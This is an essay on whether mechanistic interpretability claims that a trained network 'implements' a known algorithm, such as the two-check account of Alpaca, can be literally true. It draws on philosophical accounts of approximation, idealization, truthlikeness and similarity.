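# Whether claims that a neural network implements a known algorithm can be literally true

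## What does it mean to say that a network implements an algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain trained neural networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. Researchers often report that a network implements a particular algorithm, such as adding numbers by rotation or performing gradient descent. They mean that the network carries out a procedure people can write down, and in many cases one that was known long before anyone studied the network. The measured match between network and procedure is almost never perfect, so whether such a claim is true depends on how close the match is and how close it has to be for the word "implements" to apply.

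### Networks and algorithms

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple parts. It takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, which are the same for every input. It then adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations, which change with the input.

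*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small hand-built network to show how activations can carry information. Two units in its first layer receive the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. One computes $x_1 - x_2$, the other computes $x_2 - x_1$, and both replace negative results with zero. For the inputs 5 and 3, the activations are 2 and 0; for 4 and 4, they are 0 and 0. The activations are equal exactly when the inputs are equal, so anyone who knows the weights can tell from the activations whether the inputs match.

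Training sets the weights of a large network. The network starts with random weights, a program compares its outputs on many examples with the desired ones, and gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Engineers can inspect every weight in the resulting system, but they did not design the method it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is an odd situation in science: physicists look for mathematics that describes what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers already have the complete mathematics and run experiments to understand it.

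An algorithm is a procedure that leads from an input to an output through intermediate steps. A function is only the pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition is a function that pairs 47 and 38 with 85. A schoolchild might add the numbers in columns, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. A younger child might start at 47 and count up by one 38 times. If neither makes a mistake, the two children get the same answer to every sum, so their answers alone don't show which child uses which method.

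The two methods differ in their intermediate steps, and changing those steps reveals the difference. If the column-adder's carry is changed from 1 to 0 halfway through, the answer becomes 75. The counting method has a running total instead of a carry. That total is 57 after ten steps, and changing it to 60 at that point makes the final answer 88.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues formalize the same distinction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). A task is a function $T: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ from inputs to outputs. An algorithm for the task is a graph without loops. Its input nodes hold $x$, its output nodes hold $T(x)$, and its inner nodes hold intermediate values, each computed from the nodes that feed into it. Two algorithms for the same task can have quite different inner nodes.

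Networks can differ in this way too. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with the sequence 1 to 10, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They built each procedure by hand into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy. Sun and Toneva also scored how hard it is to tell the networks' procedures apart by their activations, from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures.

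### Interventions

Many algorithms can solve the same task, so a network's success at the task does not show how it succeeds. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give this as a common reason for studying a network's internals. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers hope to find features (properties of the input that a network represents), circuits (groups of parts that work together) and learned algorithms there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for an explanation. It is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful, which is a stronger standard, if it also matches the network's internal steps.

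The main tool for testing the stronger standard is the intervention. A researcher runs the network on some input, overwrites chosen activations at some layer, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and observes the output. The new values may be zeros, or they may come from a run on a different input. Copying activations from another run is called patching, or interchange intervention. *In-Context Algebra* (2025), for example, patches single attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. It measures the effect as the probability that the model assigns to a target answer after the patch minus the probability it assigned before. A large difference is evidence that the patched head matters for the answer.

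The presence of an algorithm's intermediate values among a network's activations is weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm, since the network may not use those values to produce its output. Similarly, a person adding in columns might have the number 57 in mind for some unrelated reason. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) describes a transformer trained to report a digit: given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, it outputs the coefficient of $B^D$ when $N$ is written in base $B$. (For 345 in base 10 and position 1, the answer is 4.) The formula $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$ gives the digit, and the network was right on 99.83% of held-out cases. Its activations contained the intermediate values that would make such a formula a plausible account of its method. But when Darade and Thorat traced and disturbed the route from the input $D$ to the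 output, they found that it carried information about $D$ alone and did not pass those values on. They tested only one route, so the formula could still play some part elsewhere in the network.

### A published claim taken apart

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. One claim that a network implements an algorithm comes from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which studied Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, small by present standards. Each prompt told the model to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise, and then gave a price. The paper concluded that Alpaca solves the problem by "implementing a causal model with two interpretable boolean variables", each of which is either true or false.

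The algorithm compares the price with the lower limit and stores true or false, does the same with the upper limit, and outputs "Yes" if both values are true. Wu and colleagues also considered alternatives. One finds the midpoint between the limits and checks whether the price lies within half the bracket's width of it. Another keeps the two limits together as a single item and does all the comparing at the end. All of these procedures give the right answer to every prompt, so they are different methods for the same task, like column addition and counting.

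The claim that Alpaca implements the algorithm needs an alignment map, a rule that translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, because no part of Alpaca is labeled "above the lower limit". At each layer and position in the prompt, Alpaca's activations form a list of 4,096 numbers. Wu and colleagues rotated this list, re-expressing it in new coordinates without changing any distances, and assigned one block of the new coordinates to each true-or-false variable. They used gradient descent to search for the rotation under which swaps in the network had the effects that the algorithm predicts.

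The domain is the set of inputs and interventions over which a claim of implementation should hold. Here it includes prices from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars, limits 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, and swaps of the two blocks. Wu and colleagues left out narrower and wider brackets because Alpaca made errors on them, and they wanted reliable behaviour to explain.

Wu and colleagues' evidence comes from interchange interventions. Suppose the limits are 1.30 and 8.55. For a price of 9.50, the lower check is true, the upper check is false, and the answer is "No". For 3.50, both checks are true. The researchers run the network on 9.50, but replace the block for the upper check with its contents from the run on 3.50. In the algorithm, the same replacement changes the answer to "Yes". If the network's answer also changes to "Yes", the network and the algorithm agree on this intervention. The interchange intervention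 accuracy is the share of interventions on which they agree. At the best location, it was 0.86 for the algorithm with two checks, compared with 0.70 for the midpoint procedure and 0.72 for the single-item procedure. At one central location, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the accuracy for the two checks from 0.83 to 0.53, about the level of chance. Wu and colleagues also learned a map for the lower check alone, using the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49. It worked just as well for the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51, which makes it unlikely that the search had only found a fit to particular numbers.

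This is good evidence that the boundary checks describe Alpaca better than the rivals do. But the algorithm is always right and Alpaca was right on 85% of prompts, so their outputs differ on this domain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that 100% interchange accuracy would let them claim to have found a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. Where the model makes errors, they expect at most partial support, but they don't include this qualification when they describe what Alpaca does.

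### Literal truth

What would it take for that unqualified sentence to be literally true? In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen described scientific realism as the view that science aims at "a literally true story of what the world is like", and that to accept a theory is to believe it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* lists his two conditions for taking a theory literally. The theory's claims must be capable of being true or false. And an interpreter may spell out what the things in the theory are, but if the theory implies that something exists, the literal reading must imply it too.

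The second condition rules out some readings of the claim about Alpaca. An interpreter can add that the lower-limit check is a block of rotated coordinates and still read the claim literally. But an interpreter who takes the claim to mean only that Alpaca answers as if it made two checks is not reading it literally, because that interpretation leaves out the checks themselves.

Van Fraassen was a constructive empiricist, not a realist. He held that the language of science should be read literally but that theories "need not be true to be good", so how to read a claim is a separate question from whether to believe it. The draft chapter *Constructive Empiricism* (2023) illustrates this with the rainbow. Talk of a coloured arch literally means a coloured arch, even though there is no arch in the sky.

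A statement is literally true if it is true at face value, with no allowance for rounding, simplification or "as if". "The table is two metres long" is literally false of a table that measures 1.998 metres, but "the table is long" may be literally true of it, because "long" doesn't mean an exact length. This definition leaves open whether "implements" is exact, like "two metres", or inexact, like "long".

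### The argument from inexact match

A simple argument leads from the inexact match to the conclusion that claims such as the one about Alpaca are false.

1. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is true only if the network matches the algorithm exactly.
2. Trained networks match known algorithms only approximately.
3. So all claims that a trained network implements a known algorithm are false.

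The conclusion follows if premise 2 holds without exception. If even one trained network matched a known algorithm exactly, the claim that it implements that algorithm could be true. Premise 1 makes an exact match necessary but does not establish that it is sufficient. Sun and Toneva think that even a successful alignment does not guarantee that a network truly implements the algorithm, but the argument does not depend on this.

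One can cite Geiger and colleagues in support of premise 1. They define implementation as causal abstraction, which requires corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm to have corresponding effects. They imagine a network that judges whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. The network follows this algorithm except in one case, where two different items put it into the state it normally has for identical ones. If the algorithm is amended to include that exception, then by their definition the network implements the amended version and, strictly speaking, not the natural one. They add that the natural algorithm may still explain more because it is simpler.

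Premise 2 is a generalization about what training produces, so it doesn't cover networks whose weights are set by hand. Roy and Karmakar (2026), in *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, chose a transformer's weights so that one pass through it reproduces one update of a known method for working out which variables cause which. In their experiments, its results matched the reference method's to floating-point precision, the limit set by the computer's rounding. So nothing about networks in general rules out an exact match.

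Some people who reject the conclusion deny premise 1. They hold that a claim of implementation can be true at face value if the network matches the algorithm closely enough or in the respects that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi already define explanatory faithfulness as a matter of degree, with an explanation being faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's. Geiger and colleagues note that causal abstraction also has an approximate version.

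Others deny premise 2. They can cite particular cases, such as the perfect alignments that Wu and colleagues say an earlier form of their method found in small networks trained for specific tasks. They can also narrow the domain to exclude the mismatches, or allow more complicated alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may take any form, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm exactly. In an experiment, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They conclude that an unrestricted notion of matching is empty.

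One can also grant both premises, accept that the claims are literally false, and deny that this counts against making them. One may hold that they are approximately true, or that researchers who make them are speaking loosely and conveying something true with a false sentence. A follower of van Fraassen could accept a claim of implementation without believing it, which would mean working within it, using it in explanations and relying on it in further research. In his account, accepting a theory still requires believing that it is right about everything people can observe unaided. People cannot observe activations unaided, so anyone who applies the idea to neural networks has to say what the claim must get right instead, perhaps the outcomes of interventions.

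## How do approximations and idealizations differ from literal truths?

Someone who grants that the claim about Alpaca is literally false may still call it approximately true, or call the algorithm an idealization of the network. These are different defences, although philosophers of science often use "approximation" and "idealization" interchangeably. Norton (2012) proposed a distinction in *Approximation and Idealization*. In his usage, an approximation is a set of statements that inexactly describes the target, which is the system a scientist wants to describe. An idealization is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties give an inexact description of some aspects of the target.

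Norton sets no limit on how inexact an approximation may be. A 10 percent error may be excellent in one setting and hopeless in another. He asks only that the same standard apply to approximations and idealizations of the same target.

### A falling body

Norton's example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. Gravity adds speed at a rate $g$, and drag takes speed away in proportion to the speed $v$ that the body already has:

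$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g - kv$$

Here $k$ is a friction coefficient, small for a medium that resists weakly. Solving the equation gives the speed after a time $t$:

$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \frac{gk^2t^3}{6} - \dots$$

Early in the fall the later terms are tiny, so the first term, $gt$, is close to the full sum. If $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared and $k$ is 0.1 per second, then after one second the full formula gives a speed of about 9.33 metres per second, while $v = gt$ gives 9.8, about 5 percent too high. Subtracting the next term, 0.49, gives 9.31, and adding the term after that gives 9.326, which agrees with the full formula to three decimal places.

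The error of $v = gt$ grows during the fall. After ten seconds the body moves at about 62 metres per second, but $gt$ is 98. A claim that $v = gt$ is a good approximation therefore needs a range of times, just as a claim of implementation needs a domain.

The equation $v = gt$ describes this body only approximately. The claim that the body's speed after one second is 9.8 metres per second is literally false, but the similar claim that its speed is within 6 percent of that value is literally true.

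The same equation, $v = gt$, exactly describes a different body, one of the same mass that falls under the same gravity in a vacuum. This imaginary body is an idealization of the real one, and Norton calls the step from the inexact description to the second system "promotion". "The body in the vacuum reaches 9.8 metres per second after one second" is literally true however much drag the real body meets, but by itself it gives no information about the real body. That requires a further claim, that the two bodies' speeds differ by only about 5 percent after one second. This is a claim of what the philosopher Ronald Giere called similarity in respects and degrees, and it can also be literally true.

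The vacuum body is neither true nor false, because it is a system and not a statement. Whether it is a good idealization depends on the question being asked. Norton points out that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when the question is how the block stacks, but not when the question is how it floats. Under his definition, the second system can be an actual object, a fiction, a mathematical object or even a part of the target.

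### Approximations without a second system

One can always turn an idealization back into an approximation by dropping the imagined system and keeping the description, for example by dropping the body falling in a vacuum and keeping $v = gt$. Promoting an approximation to an idealization is less reliable. Scientists often do it by treating the target as one of a series of systems, letting some quantity grow without bound, and taking the system at the end of the series as the idealization, but Norton shows that there may be no such system.

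A sphere of radius $r$ has surface area $4\pi r^2$ and volume $4\pi r^3/3$, so the ratio of area to volume is $3/r$. The ratio is 3 for a radius of 1 and 0.003 for a radius of 1,000, and it approaches zero as the radius grows. Zero is thus a good approximation of the ratio for very large spheres. There is no infinitely large sphere for which zero is the exact ratio, because a sphere is the set of points at a given distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from the centre. The approximation is useful even though it is not exactly true of any other system.

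Sometimes the limit does produce a system, but one with the wrong properties. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis, its ratio of area to volume approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36. In the limit, the stretched sphere becomes an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder as an idealization of a very long stretched sphere would therefore give a ratio about 15 percent too low, although the limiting number itself would be almost exactly right. Norton thinks we should go by the finite systems when such conflicts arise, since they are the ones scientists want to describe.

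Anyone who defends a false description as an idealization should be able to point to a second system that has the described properties, even if that system is only a consistent fiction or a mathematical object.

### Galilean and minimalist idealization

*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) describes idealization as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". Idealization in this sense is an activity, while Norton uses the word for a system, but the two uses are compatible. When a scientist idealizes in Weisberg's sense by deliberately leaving drag out of the theory of a falling body, the theory describes a body falling in a vacuum, which is an idealization in Norton's sense. Kinds of idealization differ in why scientists introduce the distortion and whether they mean to remove it later.

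In Galilean idealization, which the philosopher Ernan McMullin described in 1985, scientists simplify a problem to make it solvable. They adopt assumptions they know or suspect to be false, and later put back some of what they left out. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss one of McMullin's examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the nucleus as stationary, as if it were infinitely heavy. He assumed that the electron followed a definite orbit without radiating, although the physics of the time implied that it should radiate. He also ignored relativity, which matters at the speeds electrons reach in low orbits. The model still gave a value close to the measured one for the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

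A few years later, Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to Bohr's model. His version refined Bohr's energy levels and predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, which consists of small splittings in its lines. For electrons much slower than light, it gave the same results as Bohr's. Luo and Chua take this to justify using Bohr's model, because it showed that the model's success did not depend on its false assumption about relativity.

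In minimalist idealization, a scientist keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon and leaves out the rest for good. Under Boyle's law, for example, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Scientists usually explain this by treating the molecules as if they never collided with one another. Real molecules collide constantly, but in a thin gas the collisions make almost no difference to the law, so including them would lengthen the explanation without improving it.

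Nancy Cartwright argued in 1983 that a law or model can explain well without being true. McMullin replied that scientists can justify a model with false assumptions by removing those assumptions and checking what still holds. His reply suits Galilean idealizations better than minimalist ones, which nobody plans to remove. Angela Potochnik, whose criticism Luo and Chua discuss, holds that some idealizations are permanent because scientists don't aim to remove them.

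Philosophers also disagree about how much detail a scientist would have to restore to an idealized model. Weisberg holds that the ultimate goal of Galilean idealization is a complete representation of the target. Luo and Chua object that physicists never have a complete representation, and they read McMullin as asking only for a comparison with a less idealized model. Sommerfeld's model was still idealized in many ways, such as treating the proton as having no inner structure.

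Trained networks are unusual because a researcher who has the weights has, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi pointed out, a complete mathematical description of the network, and can therefore compare a proposed algorithm with the unsimplified target. Whether the remaining mismatch is a defect depends on the kind of idealization. If the two-check algorithm is a Galilean idealization of Alpaca, it is a temporary simplification, and researchers should amend it until it also gives Alpaca's wrong answers. If it is a minimalist idealization, meant to explain how Alpaca gets right answers, they may leave out whatever causes the errors, provided that it doesn't also play an important part in producing the right answers. They can test this by experiment because they have the whole network.

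### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

People who call a false claim approximately true assume that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. This is easy to accept for a single quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets, which is eight. The claim "there are nine planets" is false, but much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets". An algorithm can differ from a network in many ways at once, which makes it much less clear what "closer" means.

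Karl Popper offered the first serious definition in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He thought that even the best scientific theories are probably false, so he needed a sense in which science could progress from one false theory to a better one. He divided the consequences of a theory, meaning all the statements that follow from it logically, into true ones and false ones. Write $A_T$ and $A_F$ for the true and false consequences of theory $A$, and likewise for $B$. Then $A$ is closer to the truth than $B$ if

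$$B_T \subseteq A_T \quad \text{and} \quad A_F \subseteq B_F$$

and at least one of the two pairs of sets is not equal. In words, $A$ has all of $B$'s true consequences and adds no false ones, and it improves on $B$ in at least one of these ways.

Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory $A$ is that it is cold, rainy and windy, and theory $B$ is that it is cold, dry and windy. $A$ makes one mistake and $B$ makes two, so $A$ should count as closer to the truth. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that on Popper's definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) set out the proof in two halves in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*.

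Suppose that $A$ has a true consequence $a$ that $B$ lacks. Since $A$ is false, it also has some false consequence $f$. The statement "$a$ and $f$" follows from $A$, and it is false because $f$ is false. It does not follow from $B$, because then $a$ would follow from $B$ as well. So $A$ has a false consequence that $B$ lacks. In the weather example, $A$ has the true consequence "it is rainy" and the false consequence "it is cold and rainy", and neither follows from $B$.

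Suppose that $B$ has a false consequence $g$ that $A$ lacks. The statement "if $f$, then $g$" is true because $f$ is false, and in standard logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. This conditional follows from $B$ because $g$ does. It does not follow from $A$, because $f$ follows from $A$, and $A$ would then also entail $g$. So $A$ lacks one of $B$'s true consequences. In the example, $A$ lacks the false consequence "it is dry", but it also lacks "if it is cold, it is dry", which counts as true because it isn't cold.

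A false theory therefore can't gain a true consequence without also gaining a false one, or lose a false consequence without also losing a true one. If the two-check algorithm and the midpoint procedure are both false descriptions of Alpaca, Popper's definition can't rank either as closer to the truth, regardless of the experimental results.

If we repaired Popper's account by counting only true consequences, adding any claim that doesn't already follow from a false theory would bring the theory closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Another repair is to count only relevant consequences, which leaves out artificial ones such as "if it is cold, it is dry". Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends Popper's account of verisimilitude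 (truthlikeness) as a structural, or Pareto, criterion. A Pareto criterion ranks one thing above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It doesn't specify which respects to count, which is the part of the problem that matters most for comparing algorithms.

### Counting mistakes

Tichý's own proposal was to count mistakes. "Cold, rainy and windy" is one mistake away from the truth, "cold, dry and windy" is two away, and "cold, dry and still" is three away. For a statement that leaves some traits open, one can average the distance over all the kinds of weather it allows. "Hot, rainy and still" is false, and its distance is 1. "It is either hot or not hot" is true, but it allows all eight combinations, whose average distance is 1.5. So a false but informative statement can be closer to the whole truth than an empty true one. This result would appeal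 to anyone who prefers a slightly wrong algorithm to the safe but uninformative claim that a network somehow turns its inputs into outputs.

However, different rules can rank the same statements differently. Averaging puts "cold and dry" (2.5) closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still" (3). A rule proposed by Ilkka Niiniluoto, which also favors statements that rule out more possibilities, reverses the order. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule is right.

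Miller raised a deeper objection, which applies even to theories that leave nothing open. He introduced two new weather words. The weather is "minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or else neither, and "arizonan" if it is hot and windy or else neither. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, and the reverse, so one can describe every kind of weather in either vocabulary. But the number of mistakes changes:

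| | In ordinary words | Mistakes | In Miller's words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Theory C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Of the three false theories, Theory A is the closest to the truth when they are stated in ordinary words and the furthest from it when they are stated in Miller's. This change of vocabulary does not affect whether a theory is true, since all three are false in both, but it apparently does affect how close a theory is to the truth.

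Comparing theories numerically doesn't remove the difficulty. Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, discusses a 1975 version of the problem in which Miller ranked two theories by how close their predictions come to observation. Expressing the same predictions and observations in different variables can reverse the ranking. Eyre's proposed solution accounts for the errors and uncertainties in both the predictions and the observations.

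### Replies to Miller

Calling "minnesotan" and "arizonan" artificial combinations of real weather conditions doesn't answer Miller's argument as a matter of logic, because the definitions work equally well in the other direction. Someone who grew up with Miller's vocabulary could define "rainy" as "either both hot and minnesotan or neither" and call rain the artificial notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies that remain open.

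One reply is that only some vocabularies match the real divisions in nature, and that mistakes should be counted only in one that does. David Armstrong thought that the basic terms of a mature physics would be the best guide to which properties are genuine. But people may not know which vocabulary is right, and then they can't tell which theory is closer to the truth. Suppose they learn only that it is rainy. If the ordinary words are the right ones, they can conclude that theory A is closer than theory B, because the two disagree only about rain. But if Miller's words might be the right ones, they can't conclude this, since B comes out closer in those words when the weather is hot, rainy and windy.

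Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not express the same propositions. In ordinary words, the truth and theory A differ in one trait, so they are neighbours in the space of possible weathers. Their supposed translations into Miller's words differ in three traits, so they are not neighbours. If a possibility's identity depends partly on its place among the other possibilities, then at least one translation must be wrong, and the two rankings concern different things. But this reply makes it hard to compare theories that start from different concepts. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as basic, or with mass and momentum, and they normally regard these as versions of one theory.

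Miller's problem applies directly to neural networks, because choosing an alignment map means choosing the vocabulary used to describe the activations. Wu and colleagues found a better match for the two boundary checks than for the midpoint procedure, but they scored each algorithm by swapping its own variables, so the comparison already included a choice of variables.

The reply that some vocabularies are better than others seems more promising here than Tichý's, because researchers can intervene. According to the encyclopedia, genuine properties may be those that take part in causal relations. If someone could heat the air without affecting the rain or wind, this would change one trait in ordinary vocabulary but all three in Miller's, which is a reason to count heat, rain and wind as the separate factors. Interchange interventions can provide similar evidence about a network by showing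 whether one variable can change alone with the predicted effect. But because of Sutter and colleagues' proof, this evidence counts only if researchers have independent grounds for restricting the alignment map.

### Description or second system?

On Norton's definitions, a textbook algorithm can serve as either an inexact description of the network or a second system compared with it, depending on how a researcher uses it.

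The sentence "Alpaca checks the price against each limit and answers yes if both checks succeed" is only about Alpaca. Alpaca gives wrong answers on some prompts, so the sentence is false as a description of everything Alpaca does on the domain and is at best an approximation.

The algorithm, however, is also a mathematical object in its own right, and Norton allows such objects as idealizations. Unlike the infinitely large sphere, the two-check algorithm has definite properties. It answers every prompt correctly, including those Alpaca gets wrong. Researchers treat it as a second system whenever they compare its outputs with the network's after an interchange intervention.

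"Alpaca implements the two-check algorithm" asserts a relation between the two systems. Whether it is true depends on how closely Alpaca must match the algorithm to implement it. The algorithm's exactness does not make the sentence true, just as exact knowledge of a fall in a vacuum does not settle how fast a body falls through air. The sentence is also not false merely because the algorithm is an idealization, since an idealization may differ from its target in many ways. According to Premise 1 of the argument from inexact match, implementation requires an exact match. Norton's distinction does not support this requirement, so a defender of the premise has to derive it from the meaning of "implements".

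Whatever the percentages, the claim can also be false because one of its terms refers to nothing. Norton discusses caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century scientists believed heat to be. For antirealists, caloric theory was an inexact description whose central term referred to nothing. Realists, as Norton presents them, treat the theory as an idealization in which "caloric" referred to what physicists now call heat, in situations where no heat turns into work or work into heat. The same question arises about the lower-limit check. If some part of Alpaca plays the role that the algorithm assigns to that check, though not on every prompt, then the term refers to something real and the description is inexact about how reliably it works. If no part plays that role, the algorithm might still predict most of the answers, but the claim that Alpaca makes the check would be false.

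## What does it mean for a model to be similar to its target in some respects and degrees?

Ronald Giere, an American philosopher of science, set out his account of similarity in *Explaining Science* (1988). In his account, scientists first use equations to define a model, which is an abstract object with exactly the properties that the equations give it. The equations are true of the model by definition, so they give no information about anything real. Scientists then make a separate claim, which Giere called a theoretical hypothesis, about how the model compares with a real system. Its general form, as *Holistic Modeling* quotes it, is that a real system "is similar to a designated model in indicated respects and degrees". Such a model is an idealization in Norton's sense.

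### The Earth and the Moon

One of Giere's examples is a model of the Earth and the Moon. It contains two particles with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, a distance $r$ apart, which attract each other with a force

$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Nothing else exists in the model. The hypothesis is that the positions and velocities of the real Earth and Moon are very close to those of the two particles.

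The real bodies are not particles, and the Sun pulls on both of them, so the model is inexact. The size of the error depends on the respect in which one compares the two systems. One such respect is the time the Moon takes to go around the Earth. In the model, this time is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{a^3}{G(m_1 + m_2)}}$$

where $a$ is half the length of the orbit's long axis. Standard values for the masses and the distance give about 27.28 days. The real Moon takes about 27.32 days, measured against the stars, so the model's figure is about 0.14 percent too low. The hypothesis that the two periods agree to within 0.2 percent is therefore literally true, and the hypothesis that they agree to within 0.1 percent is literally false. The model is the same in both cases. Its inexactness doesn't make the first hypothesis false, because that hypothesis allows for an error of a stated size.

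Giere writes "very close" without giving a number. A hypothesis with such a vague degree has some borderline cases, but it can still be clearly true or clearly false. His hypothesis would be clearly false if the real Moon took ten days to orbit the Earth.

Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, preferred to describe testing a model as comparing it with the world. But he conceded that one can always describe it as finding out whether a statement about the real system is true, or close to true, and that he had no direct argument against that description.

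Giere used the same division to deal with scientific laws that have exceptions. Under Hooke's law, for example, the force a spring exerts is proportional to how far it is stretched, but real springs obey the law only within limits. Nobody can list all the exceptions in the law itself, and a general clause to cover the rest risks reducing the law to the claim that it holds except where it doesn't. Giere kept the simple law as an exact truth about an abstract spring and put the qualifications in the hypothesis, which specifies which real springs the model fits and how closely. Researchers can do the same with a textbook algorithm. Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation requires the algorithm itself to include their imagined network's one exception. On Giere's approach, a researcher can leave the natural algorithm unchanged and state the exception in the claim about the network.

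### Users and purposes

In his 2004 paper, Giere argued that a model doesn't represent anything by itself. He took the basic relation to be "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is a scientist or a scientific community, X is often a model, and W is some aspect of the world. James Watson, for example, used a tin and cardboard model to represent DNA. He claimed that the two were similar in physical structure, not in material. The angles in his model were close enough to the real bonding angles to support the conclusion that DNA is a double helix, although later measurements gave somewhat different values.

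Scientists may use different models of the same thing for different purposes. They model water as a collection of molecules to study diffusion, and as a continuous fluid to study its flow through pipes. "Water is made of molecules" and "water is continuous" contradict each other, but water can resemble a collection of molecules in how substances diffuse through it and a continuous fluid in how it flows through a pipe. Giere did not regard the two models as equals, because the molecular model can in principle explain why the continuous one works, but not vice versa.

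A modeler's purposes determine which respects matter, but not whether the hypothesis is true. An astronomer may care only about the Moon's period, but whether the model gets it right to within 0.1 percent doesn't depend on the astronomer's interests. Giere held that claims about features of the world are still objective, even though there is no objective measure of overall similarity between a model and a system.

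Including users in the account also answers the objection that similarity is symmetric but representation is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) gives the example of a photograph that represents the cracks in an aeroplane's wing. The wing does not represent the photograph, although each resembles the other. Giere (2010), in *An agent-based conception of models and scientific representation*, traced representation to the intentions of the people who use a model, and argued that this makes it legitimate to treat similarity as the basic relation between models and the world. Toon (2012) finds the appeal to scientists promising, but thinks that Giere failed to capture what they do when they represent something with a model. Intention alone is not enough for learning about a target. In another example from the encyclopedia, a diner declares that a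 salt shaker stands for Madagascar, but nobody learns anything about Madagascar from it.

In *Twilight of the Perfect Model Model* (2001), Paul Teller rejected the picture of science in which a good theory supplies a model that fits the world perfectly. According to *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), his point is that science consists entirely of idealized models that are strictly false. For example, scientists may give a single speed of sound for a sample of air, although the actual speed varies from place to place. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* adds that scientists often ought to leave such details out, because too much information hides the patterns they want to understand. Teller (2008) concluded that, since people cannot attain the full truth, they have to evaluate theories in light of their own predictive, explanatory and other interests.

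Hypotheses in Giere's form can be literally true even if Teller is right about models. "Everywhere in this sample, the speed of sound is within 1 percent of 343 metres per second" may be literally true even if the speed fluctuates. "The speed of sound in this sample is within 1 percent of 343 metres per second" is less secure at face value, because it assumes that the sample has a single speed of sound, and a margin of error doesn't help if there is no such speed.

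### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected to the notion of similarity in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, illustrates one of Goodman's arguments with a green square, a red square and a red circle. The red square resembles the green square in shape and the red circle in colour, and the figures alone don't determine which pair is more alike. Any two things are also similar in some respect. For example, the Moon and a teaspoon are both less massive than the Sun, and a network with random weights resembles column addition in that both take in and output numbers. Unless someone specifies the respects, "this network is similar to column addition" is true of every network and therefore uninformative.

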